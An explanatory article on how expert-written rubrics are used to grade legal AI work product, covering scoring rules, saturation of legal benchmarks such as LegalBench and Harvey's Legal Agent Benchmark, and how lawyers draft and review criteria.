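# Expert-written rubrics for legal AI: how to build evaluations that still separate the strongest models

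## What a rubric is and how it grades legal work

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer to one task. Teachers have marked essays this way for decades, and companies and universities now use rubrics to test legal AI, meaning software that uses large language models (LLMs) to draft memos, research points of law or review contracts. Lawyers list what a good answer to an assignment must contain, a model does the assignment, and a grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) finds that legal benchmarks have converged on this design since 2025, with an LLM as the grader.

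### The parts of a legal evaluation

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes an example task about a fictional deal in which a buyer pays $458 million for Crestview Software Solutions. The model gets a short instruction, like one a law firm partner would give a junior colleague. It has to find the change-of-control provisions in Crestview's contracts (terms that give the other side rights if the company changes hands), assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The model also gets a set of documents in which eight important contracts are mixed with other papers, such as an annual report, that may be irrelevant. Nobody tells it which files matter. The software that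 gives the model its files, tools and instructions is called the harness.

The work product is the document the model returns, in this case the memo. The rubric for the memo has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's designers planted in the files. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on the underlying facts, the severity of the problem, the money at stake and the recommended action. The memo meets one criterion if it reports that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. A harder criterion requires the total financial exposure across the agreements. The grader marks each criterion pass or fail, and a scoring rule turns the marks into a number. A lawyer can do the grading, but at this scale the grader is usually an LLM judge, a second model that reads the memo and marks each criterion.

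Rubrics vary in length. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's benchmark of finance and law questions, experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question, with a median of 17 for the legal questions. The average is about 19 in *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, and around 60 in LAB. Writing rubrics takes expensive expert time. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practising US attorneys wrote each research question together with a model answer, a list of sources and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and at least one other attorney reviewed the result. Each question took about four attorney-hours.

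A model's performance on one task is little evidence of its overall ability, because it may be good at change-of-control clauses and poor at everything else. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring rule, so that people can run many models on it and compare them. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form: a set of inputs, the desired output for each, and a metric that summarizes how the actual outputs compare with the desired ones in a single number. LAB's first release has 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In a benchmark like this, the rubric takes the place of the desired output and describes what acceptable answers have in common, without writing any of them out.

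### From fixed answers to work product

Earlier legal benchmarks did write the answer out. For *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), law students marked 41 types of clause in 510 contracts, and lawyers checked their work. A model then had to highlight the same passages. A program counted a highlight as a match if the number of words the two passages shared, divided by the number of distinct words in both together, was at least 0.5. CUAD covers only finding the clauses. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from "counseling", the senior lawyer's work of telling a client what a clause means for its business and what to do about it.

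*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) goes further in testing reasoning but still uses questions with fixed answers. Of its 162 tasks, 112 are two-way classifications and 35 are multiple choice. In one item, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the contract is governed by the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of US rules on the sale of goods, or by the general common law. The Code governs because a bike is a good, and no lawyer would dispute that. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues chose questions with undisputed answers, and they warn that LegalBench is no help where "reasonable minds may differ". They also took a small step towards grading legal writing as lawyers read it. For some tasks, they had the model explain its answer, and graded the explanation both for errors and for whether it contained any analysis. An explanation that restated the rule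 and named the right result could be free of errors but contain no analysis.

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,696 multiple-choice questions and 2,841 open questions drawn from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. For the open questions, LLM judges compare the model's essay with a reference answer from the exam. The essay's wording can differ from the reference, but the reference gives only one way to reach the result. Nagl notes that a judge working this way tends to disagree with human graders about answers that reach the result another way.

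Cost was the main reason evaluations used fixed answers for so long. A program can mark a multiple-choice test for free, whereas a lawyer qualified to read a thousand memos may charge upwards of $1,000 an hour. In a 2024 chapter, Guha and colleagues accept the argument about cost but point out that the format doesn't test finding the relevant legal principle and applying it to the facts, which makes up most of a lawyer's written answer. Harvey's lawyers built the tasks described in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) from time entries, the records that law firms use to bill clients. They wrote a separate rubric for each task because assessing risk or drafting a document does not fit a multiple-choice question.

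Work of this kind has no answer key, since nobody can list every acceptable memo. Competent lawyers may also disagree about the conclusion. German examination law gives candidates the right not to have a solution marked wrong if it is defensible and they have argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. Experts disagree about quality too. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grades was .58, where 1 would be perfect. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Those graders had a model solution but no list of what each part was worth. In another mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points in the group without such a list and 2.94 in the group with one. A rubric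 therefore seems to reduce disagreement between graders but not eliminate it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* why court outcomes can't replace opinion in grading legal work. A strong brief can lose on bad facts, and a weak one can win because the law favours the client. They also find no settled standard for evaluating legal AI. Some benchmarks use rubrics, while others have experts pick the better of two answers.

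### One answer, three scores

Even after everyone has agreed on the rubric and on every verdict, the score depends on how the designers add up. An invented example shows by how much. A client is selling all its shares, and the sale closes on 30 June. Its most important supply contract treats a change of control as an assignment, which needs the supplier's written consent. The request must reach the supplier at least 30 days before closing. The supplier may refuse for any reason, and may end the contract if the sale goes ahead without consent. The partner's instruction is: "Do we need the supplier's consent, and what should we do?" The model answers:

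> Yes. The contract treats a change of control as an assignment, so the sale needs the supplier's written consent. The request must arrive by 31 May. If the sale closes without consent, the supplier may end the contract. We recommend making consent a condition of closing. The supplier cannot refuse without a reasonable ground, so the risk to the deal is low.

The rubric has four positive criteria, which describe what the answer should contain, and one negative criterion, which describes a fault. The weights follow the *PRBench* scale of −10 to +10.

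| Criterion: the answer... | Weight | True of this answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| states that the sale needs the supplier's consent | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| gives 31 May as the last day for the request | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| warns that the supplier may end the contract if the sale closes without consent | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| recommends making consent a condition of closing | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| states that the supplier needs a reasonable ground to refuse | −10 | Yes | −10 |

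The weighted score, in the formula that Akyürek and colleagues use, is the sum of all points divided by the sum of the positive weights:

(8 + 5 + 4 + 3 − 10) / (8 + 5 + 4 + 3) = 10 / 20 = **50%**

The criterion pass rate ignores the weights and gives the share of criteria that the answer passes. An answer passes a negative criterion by avoiding the fault, so this answer passes four out of five, or **80%**. The all-pass result is stricter and gives no credit for the task unless the answer passes every criterion, so this one **fails**. Across a benchmark, a model's all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which its answers pass every criterion.

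Someone who saw only the 80% would expect a decent draft with a gap in it. Someone who saw only the 50% would expect a half-finished job, and someone who saw only the fail would assume the memo shouldn't be sent out. A supervising lawyer would probably agree with the fail. Most of the memo is right, but the last sentence says the supplier has little room to refuse when it can refuse at will, and the client may well plan the sale around that mistake.

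Suppose a second model avoids the false sentence but omits the deadline. Its answer also passes 80% of the criteria and fails the all-pass test. Only the weighted score separates the two answers, giving the second 75% and the first 50%, because the false sentence carries a penalty of −10. With a penalty of −5, the two would tie at 75%, and at −4 the first would score higher. The rubric's author therefore makes a legal judgement, before any model has answered, about whether a false assurance is worse than a missed deadline. The score also depends on the formula. Akyürek and colleagues offer another version that shifts the scale so that the worst possible answer gets zero, and on that version the first answer scores 67%.

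Harvey has changed the main score it reports. In 2024 it reported a weighted score, which it interpreted as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model had completed. For LAB it uses the all-pass rule. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk may change the economics of the deal. The choice of score greatly affects how capable the models look. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run of LAB by a company that tests AI models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led in November 2026, meeting 96.3% of the criteria and passing 27.1% of the tasks.

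### What a difference in scores has to show

People mostly use such scores to decide which of two strong models does better legal work. Whether the scores can support that decision depends on their construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Here the phenomenon is the quality of legal work as lawyers judge it, and a score can come to differ from that quality at several points.

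The scoring rule can affect which model ranks higher. Vals AI tested models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. Meta's Wonder Full passed 23.3% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also uses Harvey's private tasks, but with different judges and an extra rule. It gives a task no credit if the work product contains a material hallucination, which is a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. On this benchmark, Astra scored 15.0% and Wonder Full 13.1%, even though Wonder Full still met more of the individual criteria. Wonder Full averaged 0.62 material hallucinations per task and Astra 0.06. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the extra rule may not explain the whole reversal, but a lawyer choosing between these models would want to know which kind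 of failure the score counts.

Criteria can also miss what makes one answer better. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes two systems that mention the correct legal standard, but only one applies it to the facts and deals with competing readings. Both would pass a criterion that checks only for the mention. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters and is promoting its product, CoCounsel, though the point does not depend on that. The same article reports that attorneys preferred CoCounsel's answer to the expert's own reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. If a rubric contains only what its author thought of, it cannot credit a model for good points the author missed.

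For a higher score to mean better legal work, the criteria have to cover what lawyers care about, and the scoring rule has to count them roughly as lawyers would. The models need to have worked under the same conditions, on tasks they had not seen in training. The grader's mistakes must not create or hide a gap between the models' scores. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce, which is a real worry with 120 tasks. On Vals AI's board, Gemini 4 Argon leads the second-placed model by two and a half tasks (the half arises because Vals AI averages two judges). There also has to be a gap in the first place, and by criterion pass rate the top five models on that board are within one percentage point of each other. The ability of a criterion, a task or a whole benchmark to separate better models from worse ones is called its discrimination.

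## Saturation: when a benchmark stops telling strong models apart

A benchmark can stop separating the best models from one another while still separating good models from poor ones. On October 1, 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's leaderboard for LegalBench, the fixed-answer test from Guha and colleagues, scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. Llama 2 (7B), a small model from 2023, scored 51.87%. The top three are clearly better than Llama 2, but their scores give a buyer almost no reason to choose one over another.

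### Saturation, stagnation, human level and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be due to chance, and are also near the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a model could in practice achieve. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated. It may become useful again if a better kind of model pulls ahead.

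The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working code, so models couldn't earn those points by getting better at programming. A legal benchmark with mistakes in its rubrics has the same problem. Since hardly anyone measures how common these mistakes are, it's often hard to tell whether models that plateau at 80% have stopped improving or have reached the highest score the benchmark allows.

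Neither condition mentions human performance. In Vals AI's October 2025 comparison of legal research tools, every AI product scored higher than the lawyers who served as the baseline. The specialist legal products still scored higher than the general-purpose one, and one of them, Counsel Stack, came first on all three measures. A test can therefore still rank systems when all of them outscore the lawyers. Akhtar and colleagues' practical reason for leaving humans out of the definition is that few benchmarks have a good human baseline.

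A model has mastered a task if it can do it reliably, including on cases that the benchmark leaves out. A high score on easy questions is poor evidence of mastery. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a press release in which Paxton AI, a legal software company, advertised an accuracy of over 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The questions asked whether one court case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that only count the words in a passage, ignoring their order, answer nearly all of these questions correctly.

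### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure the first condition on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the top models are harder to tell apart.

A model's score depends partly on which questions the test includes. The standard error estimates how far the score would typically move with a new set of similar questions. For a model that gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s)/n), so a score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

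Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller effective test size, *n* raised to the power α. They set α to 0.5, which gives the square root of *n*. One hundred questions then count as ten, and the standard error in the example grows to 9.5 points. They use this adjustment because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full *n*, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated.

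The next step compares the best model's score, s₁, with the score of the model in k-th place, sₖ. Akhtar and colleagues use the fifth model, because most leaderboards in their sample cover only five to seven recent, highly capable models. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + sₖ(1 − sₖ)/n^α )

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives the normalised gap, and the index follows from that:

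R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

On LegalBench the fifth model scored 87.26%, which is 1.30 points behind the first. Vals AI's leaderboard doesn't give the number of questions, so suppose there are 10,000. The effective test size is then 100, and

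SE = √(0.8856 × 0.1144/100 + 0.8726 × 0.1274/100) = 0.046

R = 0.0130 / 0.046 = 0.28

S = exp(−0.28²) = **0.92**

That is very high saturation, but the result depends heavily on the discount for test size:

| Assumed number of questions | S with the discount (α = 0.5) | S with the usual standard error (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 0.78 | practically 0 |

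With 10,000 questions and the usual standard error, the first and fifth models are 2.8 standard errors apart. That is above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, so the first model is probably better than the fifth at LegalBench questions. But the top three models are only 0.26 points apart, and by the same formula even 100,000 questions would not separate them.

When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the 60 benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more trustworthy for ranking benchmarks than for judging whether any one of them is saturated.

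The index also leaves out the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, and any group of closely matched top models is near that score by definition. In their own examples, Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, gets 0.92, and its top model scored 99.2%. LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, gets 0.99, although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation, but they had to look at the scores themselves to do so.

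### What goes with saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their 60 benchmarks from those that large AI developers had used in their own reports between 2022 and 2025, including LegalBench. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60, and very high in 14.

A different test finds far fewer saturated benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05. Only four were. The median model is usually much weaker than the fifth-best, so this test catches only benchmarks that hardly separate any models. LegalBench probably wouldn't count as saturated, since the median model on Vals AI's leaderboard is 6.5 points behind the leader. The test is reasonable for checking whether benchmarks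 can rank a wide range of models, which was the paper's aim, but a law firm choosing between the leading models needs to know how far apart those models are.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties of the benchmarks together, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this simple trend is not statistically significant. Older benchmarks are probably more saturated because developers keep improving their models against the same fixed target, but the data can't establish the cause.

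Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. Adding questions reduces the standard error, which lowers the index even if every model's score stays the same. Larger tests still have a real advantage, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test questions private and conclude that benchmark designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. The evidence on answer format is stronger. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers and the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice were of similar age, and their saturation did not differ meaningfully. Replacing multiple-choice questions with written answers apparently doesn't keep a benchmark useful for longer. How far this applies to legal memos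 is uncertain, because the open-ended group includes mathematics problems and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that their standard error does not suit scores that depend on a judge.

Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the reasoning tests ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. That is encouraging for rubrics written by lawyers. However, crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the effect of age is hard to remove completely in a sample of 60. Multilingual benchmarks, for example, looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

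### The record of four legal benchmarks

Scores on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's set of tasks from law firm billing records, neared full marks less than two years after its release. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that they rose from 60% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to 90% for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Harvey gives one round figure for each group of three models, so readers can't compute the index or tell which model was ahead. In February 2026 Harvey announced extensions with more than five times as much data, one of which consists of legal research problems chosen partly because current models do badly on them.

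Gains on LegalBench have slowed more gradually. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo scores 80.46%, GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 86.02%, and the best model of October 2026 scores two and a half points higher than GPT-5. Vals AI considers the overall score "largely saturated" and recommends looking at each question type separately. The best models score about 92% on spotting legal issues and drawing conclusions, but the top score is 84% on rhetorical analysis, where the model has to recognise the function of an argument in a legal text.

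Vals AI's *CaseLaw* tested models on questions about Canadian court decisions. When models reached almost 90%, Vals AI and the legal technology company Jurisage wrote a second version with harder questions about more recent cases, and no model got above 80%. By May 2026 Vals AI had retired the second version too, saying that performance had saturated. Its final scores don't fit the definition of saturation well. Grok 4.3 led with 79.31% and GPT-5.1 followed with 73.42%, so the leaders were neither close together nor, as far as anyone knows, near the ceiling. But the test had only 104 questions, which makes a six-point lead about one standard error, and a larger test might have shown whether Grok 4.3 really was better.

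*Legal Research Bench* is the clearest case of stagnation. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second at 55.29%. The test has 208 questions and gives credit only for fully correct answers, so Gemini 4 Carbon got 116 right, the three tied models got 115 each, and the fifth model got 114. The index is 0.997, or 0.96 with the usual standard error, so the discount for test size makes little difference here. Yet the leader fails 44% of the questions, and the top scores are lower still on Vals AI's run of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

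The leading score on *Legal Research Bench* has risen since its release, when Claude Opus 4.8 was first with 42.9% on the full set of 413 questions. Even then, only two of the twelve pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard differed reliably. *Legal Research Bench* compared each pair question by question, which is more sensitive than comparing overall scores. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. *Legal Research Bench* concludes that its leaderboard supports tiers rather than a strict ranking.

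Models with almost the same total score may have different strengths. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 60% of the 57 criminal law questions and Claude Opus 5 passed 44%, a gap of nine questions. In business and commercial law, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% of the 43 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 47%, a gap of seven. The criminal law result would interest a firm that does only criminal defence. But these are small numbers of questions, and anyone who searches eight areas of law for the biggest differences will find some that are due to chance.

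### Is saturation simply success?

One could argue that if all the leading models can do the work, saturation is good news, and a harder test would only create differences that no client would notice. Akhtar and colleagues partly agree. They regard saturation as neutral and accept that scores near the ceiling of a well-designed test may mean that models have mastered the task. Harvey sees the rise in BigLaw Bench scores as real progress. In its example, a task asks models to list out-of-court statements that do not count as hearsay under US evidence law, and separately those that do but are admissible anyway. Early models mixed up or even swapped the two groups, and most models now get them right.

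The objection is sound for tasks like that one. It is much weaker for legal benchmarks in general, because a benchmark with high scores may test only a small part of legal work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fourth of 149 models on LegalBench, with 87.40%, but 67th of 91 on *Legal Research Bench*, with 20.67%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks 51st on LegalBench but passes 43.75% of the research questions. This isn't a flaw in LegalBench, which was never a test of research, but a firm that assumed models with near-equal LegalBench scores were equally good at legal work could have chosen badly. LegalBench's questions also have undisputed answers, and the best model still gets more than one in ten of them wrong.

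The scoring rule can also make models look more successful than they are. When *Legal Research Bench* came out, its top five models had weighted scores, which give partial credit, between 82.7% and 85.6%. Their all-pass rates ranged from 30.8% to 42.9%. The index is 0.94 for the weighted scores and 0.52 for the all-pass rates, although both come from the same answers. With partial credit, the five models looked almost equal and the benchmark looked almost solved. Yet more than half of the best model's answers lacked something the attorneys required or cited a source that failed verification.

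Whether tied models are equally capable also affects what a buyer should pay. On *Legal Research Bench*, Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 55.29%, but the first costs $0.59 per question and the second $23.06. If the two are equally good at legal research, there is little reason to pay 39 times as much. But with only 208 questions, a true difference of five points could easily go undetected.

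## How lawyers write the criteria

A model cannot earn credit for a point that the rubric's author missed, so a benchmark's ability to separate strong models depends heavily on work that lawyers do before any model answers.

### From a client matter to a list of issues

The lawyers first need an assignment that someone in practice would hand out. Grupen and colleagues started from matters that practising lawyers had handled and broke them into the jobs a firm would give a junior lawyer. The resulting instructions average only fifty words. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues asked for questions that experts or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam-style ones. *LexRubric* takes 622 questions from more than 50,000 asked by real users, rewrites those whose wording was unclear, and adds 250 that legal experts wrote in the style of the Chinese judicial examination.

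Many assignments also need a file. For the Crestview memo, Harvey's designers built the file and planted the legal issues in it. The large advantage of planting is that the designers know what there is to find, while someone who writes a rubric for a real file has to find the issues first and may overlook one. But planted issues may be tidier than real ones. micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, a rival benchmark written by practising lawyers, makes this complaint about Harvey's tasks.

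For *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) made real Chinese cases harder to read by leaving out key facts and adding emotional or misleading statements typical of clients. For example, a client may say that someone "defrauded" them when the offence is illegal fundraising. In the consultation tasks, each criterion concerns a decisive fact the client left out, and the model earns the points by asking about it.

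Lawyers then turn each issue into criteria. The Crestview rubric has 57 criteria, including some that involve several contracts at once. One requires a single timeline for all the consents and waivers, and another requires the memo to reconcile the contracts' inconsistent definitions of a change of control. A memo that summarized each contract competently but separately would fail both criteria.

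The criteria in Harvey's benchmark carry no weights, but an issue with more criteria counts more towards the criterion pass rate. An issue with nine criteria, for example, counts more than twice as much as an issue with four. This implicit weighting does not affect the all-pass result.

Some benchmarks reuse one list of criteria across many tasks. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses a single 26-item rubric for 100 summaries of legal cases. Experts took more than ten hours to write the rubric. GPT-4o then extracts the right content for each item, such as the remedy the claimant sought, from a human-written summary of each case. A shared rubric works here because every case summary needs roughly the same things. The nine issues in Crestview's contracts are specific to that deal, so its memo needs its own list.

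### Rules for a good criterion

Akyürek and colleagues gave PRBench's 182 experts rules that amount to six requirements:

- Correct: the criterion contains no errors or misconceptions.
- Atomic: it checks exactly one thing.
- Objective: it is either true or false of an answer, and most readers would agree which.
- Self-contained: its text includes all the information needed to grade the answer.
- No overlap: no two criteria check the same point, so a model does not lose marks twice for one mistake.
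- Complete: together, the criteria cover every aspect of a perfect answer.

*LexRubric* has almost the same rules, but it requires only relative completeness and adds that each criterion must be relevant to the question.

A reviewer who reads one criterion at a time can miss overlaps and gaps in the list. PRBench's sample rubric has an overlap. It grades advice to a lawyer whose client, a man in New Hampshire, used his phone to record a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested the man in his driveway, and he now faces a wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. One criterion gives 8 points for stating that the officer could not reasonably expect to go unrecorded in public. Another gives 8 for saying the same about the inside of the house, and a third gives 8 for saying that the officer had no reasonable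 expectation of privacy in either place. A fourth, rated "critically important" and so worth at least 8, rewards the same point about the driveway. An answer can earn 32 points or more for essentially one argument, while citing the leading federal case earns 10.

Negative criteria can penalize irrelevant material as well as false statements. One PRBench criterion penalizes an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. BigLaw Bench likewise gives points for meeting a task's requirements and deducts points for errors. An independent guide, also titled *BigLaw Bench*, describes the benchmark's rubrics as long prose texts that score both substance and structure. Harvey's newer benchmark replaced these with about 75,000 short pass-or-fail criteria.

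PRBench's experts set each weight by choosing one of six severity levels and then a number within it. Points the answer must include to address the question get 8 to 10, points that improve an acceptable answer get 4 to 7, and optional extras get 1 to 3. The negative levels run from irrelevant tangents, at −1 to −3, to errors that make the whole answer invalid or harmful, at −8 to −10. Choosing the level first is meant to make the weights more consistent, since two lawyers are more likely to agree that a point is essential than that it is worth 9 instead of 8.

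### Three weak criteria, rewritten

The weak criteria below are invented for the Crestview memo, as are the hosting contract and the dollar amounts.

| Weak criterion | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Thoroughly analyses the Pinnacle licence. | States that the Pinnacle licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. |
| Identifies that the hosting contract requires consent, gives the deadline and recommends a next step. | (1) States that the hosting contract requires the supplier's written consent. (2) States that the request must arrive at least 30 days before closing. (3) Recommends asking for consent before the buyer signs, or making it a condition of closing. |
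| Calculates the correct total financial exposure. | Gives the total exposure as $27.7 million, or as $39.7 million if it includes the $12 million of annual revenue from customers who could terminate. |

The word "thoroughly" makes the first criterion hard to apply. One grader may expect a discussion of royalties and sublicensing, while another is satisfied with a paragraph. A long memo may also look thorough without mentioning that the licence stops being exclusive, which is what the buyer most needs to know. The rewritten criterion names that fact, but it no longer tests whether the memo explains why the fact matters. The author could add a second criterion requiring the memo to warn that Pinnacle could license the same technology to Crestview's competitors once exclusivity ends.

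The second criterion combines three requirements. A memo that gives the consent rule and the deadline but no recommendation fails it, just like a memo that never mentions the contract. After the criterion is split into three, the first memo passes two of them. The split raises that memo's criterion pass rate and shows a developer what went wrong, but it doesn't change the all-pass result. Splitting too far, such as adding separate criteria for the supplier's name and the contract date, would mostly add marks that every competent memo gets.

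To apply the third criterion, a grader would have to read eight contracts and add up the exposure. An LLM judge that sees only the memo and the rubric might accept any plausible figure. Putting the correct figure in the rubric solves that problem, but lawyers may count exposure differently. Suppose the sale would trigger an $18 million loan repayment, $6.2 million in payments to executives and a $3.5 million termination fee, for a total of $27.7 million. A cautious lawyer might add the revenue that Crestview would lose if customers left. Both totals are defensible unless the instruction defines exposure, so the rewritten criterion accepts both.

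Some criteria still overlap. The Crestview rubric checks the money at stake in individual issues as well as the total, so a memo with one wrong amount will probably fail two criteria. An author might reasonably accept this, because the board will read the total and may never look at the separate amounts.

### Dimensions

Several benchmarks sort their criteria into dimensions to show where a model is strong or weak. The six dimensions in *LexRubric* are mostly qualities of an answer: legal accuracy, reasoning and logic, completeness, clarity and structure, task compliance, and ethics and safety. The six in *PLawBench* follow a lawyer's work more closely: identifying issues and facts, legal reasoning, applying legal knowledge, awareness of procedure and strategy, constructing claims and outcomes, and compliance with professional norms. If a memo recommends suing in the wrong court, *PLawBench*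 counts the mistake as a problem with procedure, whereas *LexRubric* would probably count it under legal accuracy, together with every other misstatement of law.

Scores on individual dimensions can reveal differences that don't appear in the overall score. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall score on *LexRubric*, 75.2%, but scored only 42.6% on ethics and safety, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 72.7%. That dimension has 500 of the 12,337 criteria, so it has little influence on the overall score. About two thirds of the criteria concern legal accuracy or reasoning, which seems right for legal advice, but a firm that worries about overconfident advice may also want to check the ethics and safety score.

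Some criteria are hard to assign to a single dimension. micro1 sorts its 2,236 criteria by whether they concern the issue, the rule, its application or the conclusion, a structure American law students learn as IRAC. All three judges on a panel agreed on how to sort 78% of them. For the 39 criteria on which all three disagreed, micro1's legal research lead decided. Small differences between models on one dimension may therefore partly reflect how the criteria were sorted.

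### Review by other lawyers

In PRBench, a second expert reviews and edits each task and gives the author feedback. Software then checks whether the criteria follow the drafting rules, and staff review a random sample. In a final study, experts who had not written the task agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were well constructed, accurate and relevant.

This is good evidence that most individual criteria are sound. But if the disagreements were spread evenly, a legal rubric of median length, with 17 criteria, would contain about one that another expert rejects. The study also provides little evidence that rubrics are free of overlap or gaps, because the reviewers judged each criterion separately. A reviewer could approve all four privacy criteria in the wiretapping rubric, since each may be correct on its own. Noticing that a criterion is missing is also harder than approving a finished one.

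The procedure for *LexRubric* is better at finding gaps. Several experts independently drafted a rubric for the same question, and the team merged the drafts, so a point that one lawyer forgot could appear in another's version. Before starting, the experts agreed on standards for recurring situations, such as emergencies and questions with missing facts. All 872 original tasks went through three rounds with different experts, at a total cost of about $154,000. The team later dropped 223 tasks, mainly because they did not separate stronger models from weaker ones well enough. That makes the cost about $237 per remaining task, or $12.50 per criterion.

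Shi and colleagues chose 17 of their 39 legal experts to lead the checking, based on whose work best matched the researchers' requirements and way of reasoning. This should make the rubrics more consistent, but it probably also makes the check less independent, since lawyers who approached the cases differently were less likely to become reviewers.

### What lawyers wrote and what software generated

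Nearly all these benchmarks describe their criteria as the work of experts, but software had a part in several of them.

| Benchmark | Questions and files | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| BigLaw Bench | Harvey's lawyers wrote the tasks by hand | Harvey's lawyers wrote them and keep them private |
| PRBench | Experts wrote the questions; models wrote the earlier replies in longer conversations | Experts wrote them; software checked them against the rules |
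| *LexRubric* | Real users and legal experts wrote the questions | Experts wrote them; software helped repair faulty ones, and experts approved the changes |
| PLawBench | Experts adapted court judgments, consultation records and law firm cases | Experts wrote them |
| LegalReasonBench | Practising lawyers wrote the assignments and assembled the files | Practising lawyers wrote them |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, May 2026 | Real matters were the starting point; software helped generate scenarios and documents | Harvey describes them as expert-written |
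| Legal Agent Benchmark, August 2026 expansion | Software generated the files from short specifications | They follow from answers computed from the specifications |

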